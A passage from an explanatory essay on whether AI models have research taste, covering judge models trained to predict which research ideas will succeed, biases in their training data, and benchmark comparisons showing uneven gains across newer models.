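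Another approach is to train a separate model to judge ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a data set built from public benchmark results. The model is given a research goal and two competing ideas, and predicts which idea scored better. Such a model could shortlist ideas before anyone uses computing power to test them.

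A judge wouldn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose 5 per cent of ideas work, and the judge approves 60 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad. Among the approved ideas, 7.3 per cent work (0.03 / 0.41). Testing only those would produce nearly 50 per cent more successes from the same chips, and reading a proposal takes far less computation than training a model to test it. GPT-5.4 has already shown some skill at this, usually picking the right one of four approaches in Wu and colleagues' forecasting study.

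What the judge learns depends on its training examples. Published results leave out most failures, though a large laboratory has its own records. Some researchers have instead trained judges on citations or journal decisions. Trehan and Chopra object that these partly measure fame and prestige, and take years to accumulate. AI reviewers have a different bias. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than experts do, so a model trained to score well with them might produce careful but dull ideas.

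Even good records cover only methods that people have already tried. Recurrent networks repeatedly won in translation results up to 2016, so a judge trained on those results might have rated the transformer poorly. Such a judge would probably be most reliable for improvements to current methods and least reliable for ideas that replace them. A judge trained on results from small experiments could also learn to favor ideas that stop working at full scale. Si, Yang and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas still worked at that scale.

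### Does taste improve with newer models?

There are some signs that it does. In the same group's search experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mostly stalled early. In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 did shallower literature reviews and wrote much worse papers when it did not reason at length. Reviewers of the *IdeaTaste* proposals also rated every later model well above Llama 4 Scout.

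But the improvement is uneven. The newest model in *IdeaTaste*, released in September 2026, scored lower on expected success than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, although its proposals did better on several other measures. The four models released in 2026 also matched fewer human ideas than the two older ones, even though they may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. None of the six was among the strongest models available, so the benchmark may understate what the best agents can do.

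More reasoning and better harnesses have not yet removed the failures in long projects. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to read the pilot logs and redesign the harness to stop the agents from repeating their mistakes. The model made one of those same mistakes when it made sweeping changes based on a single run.
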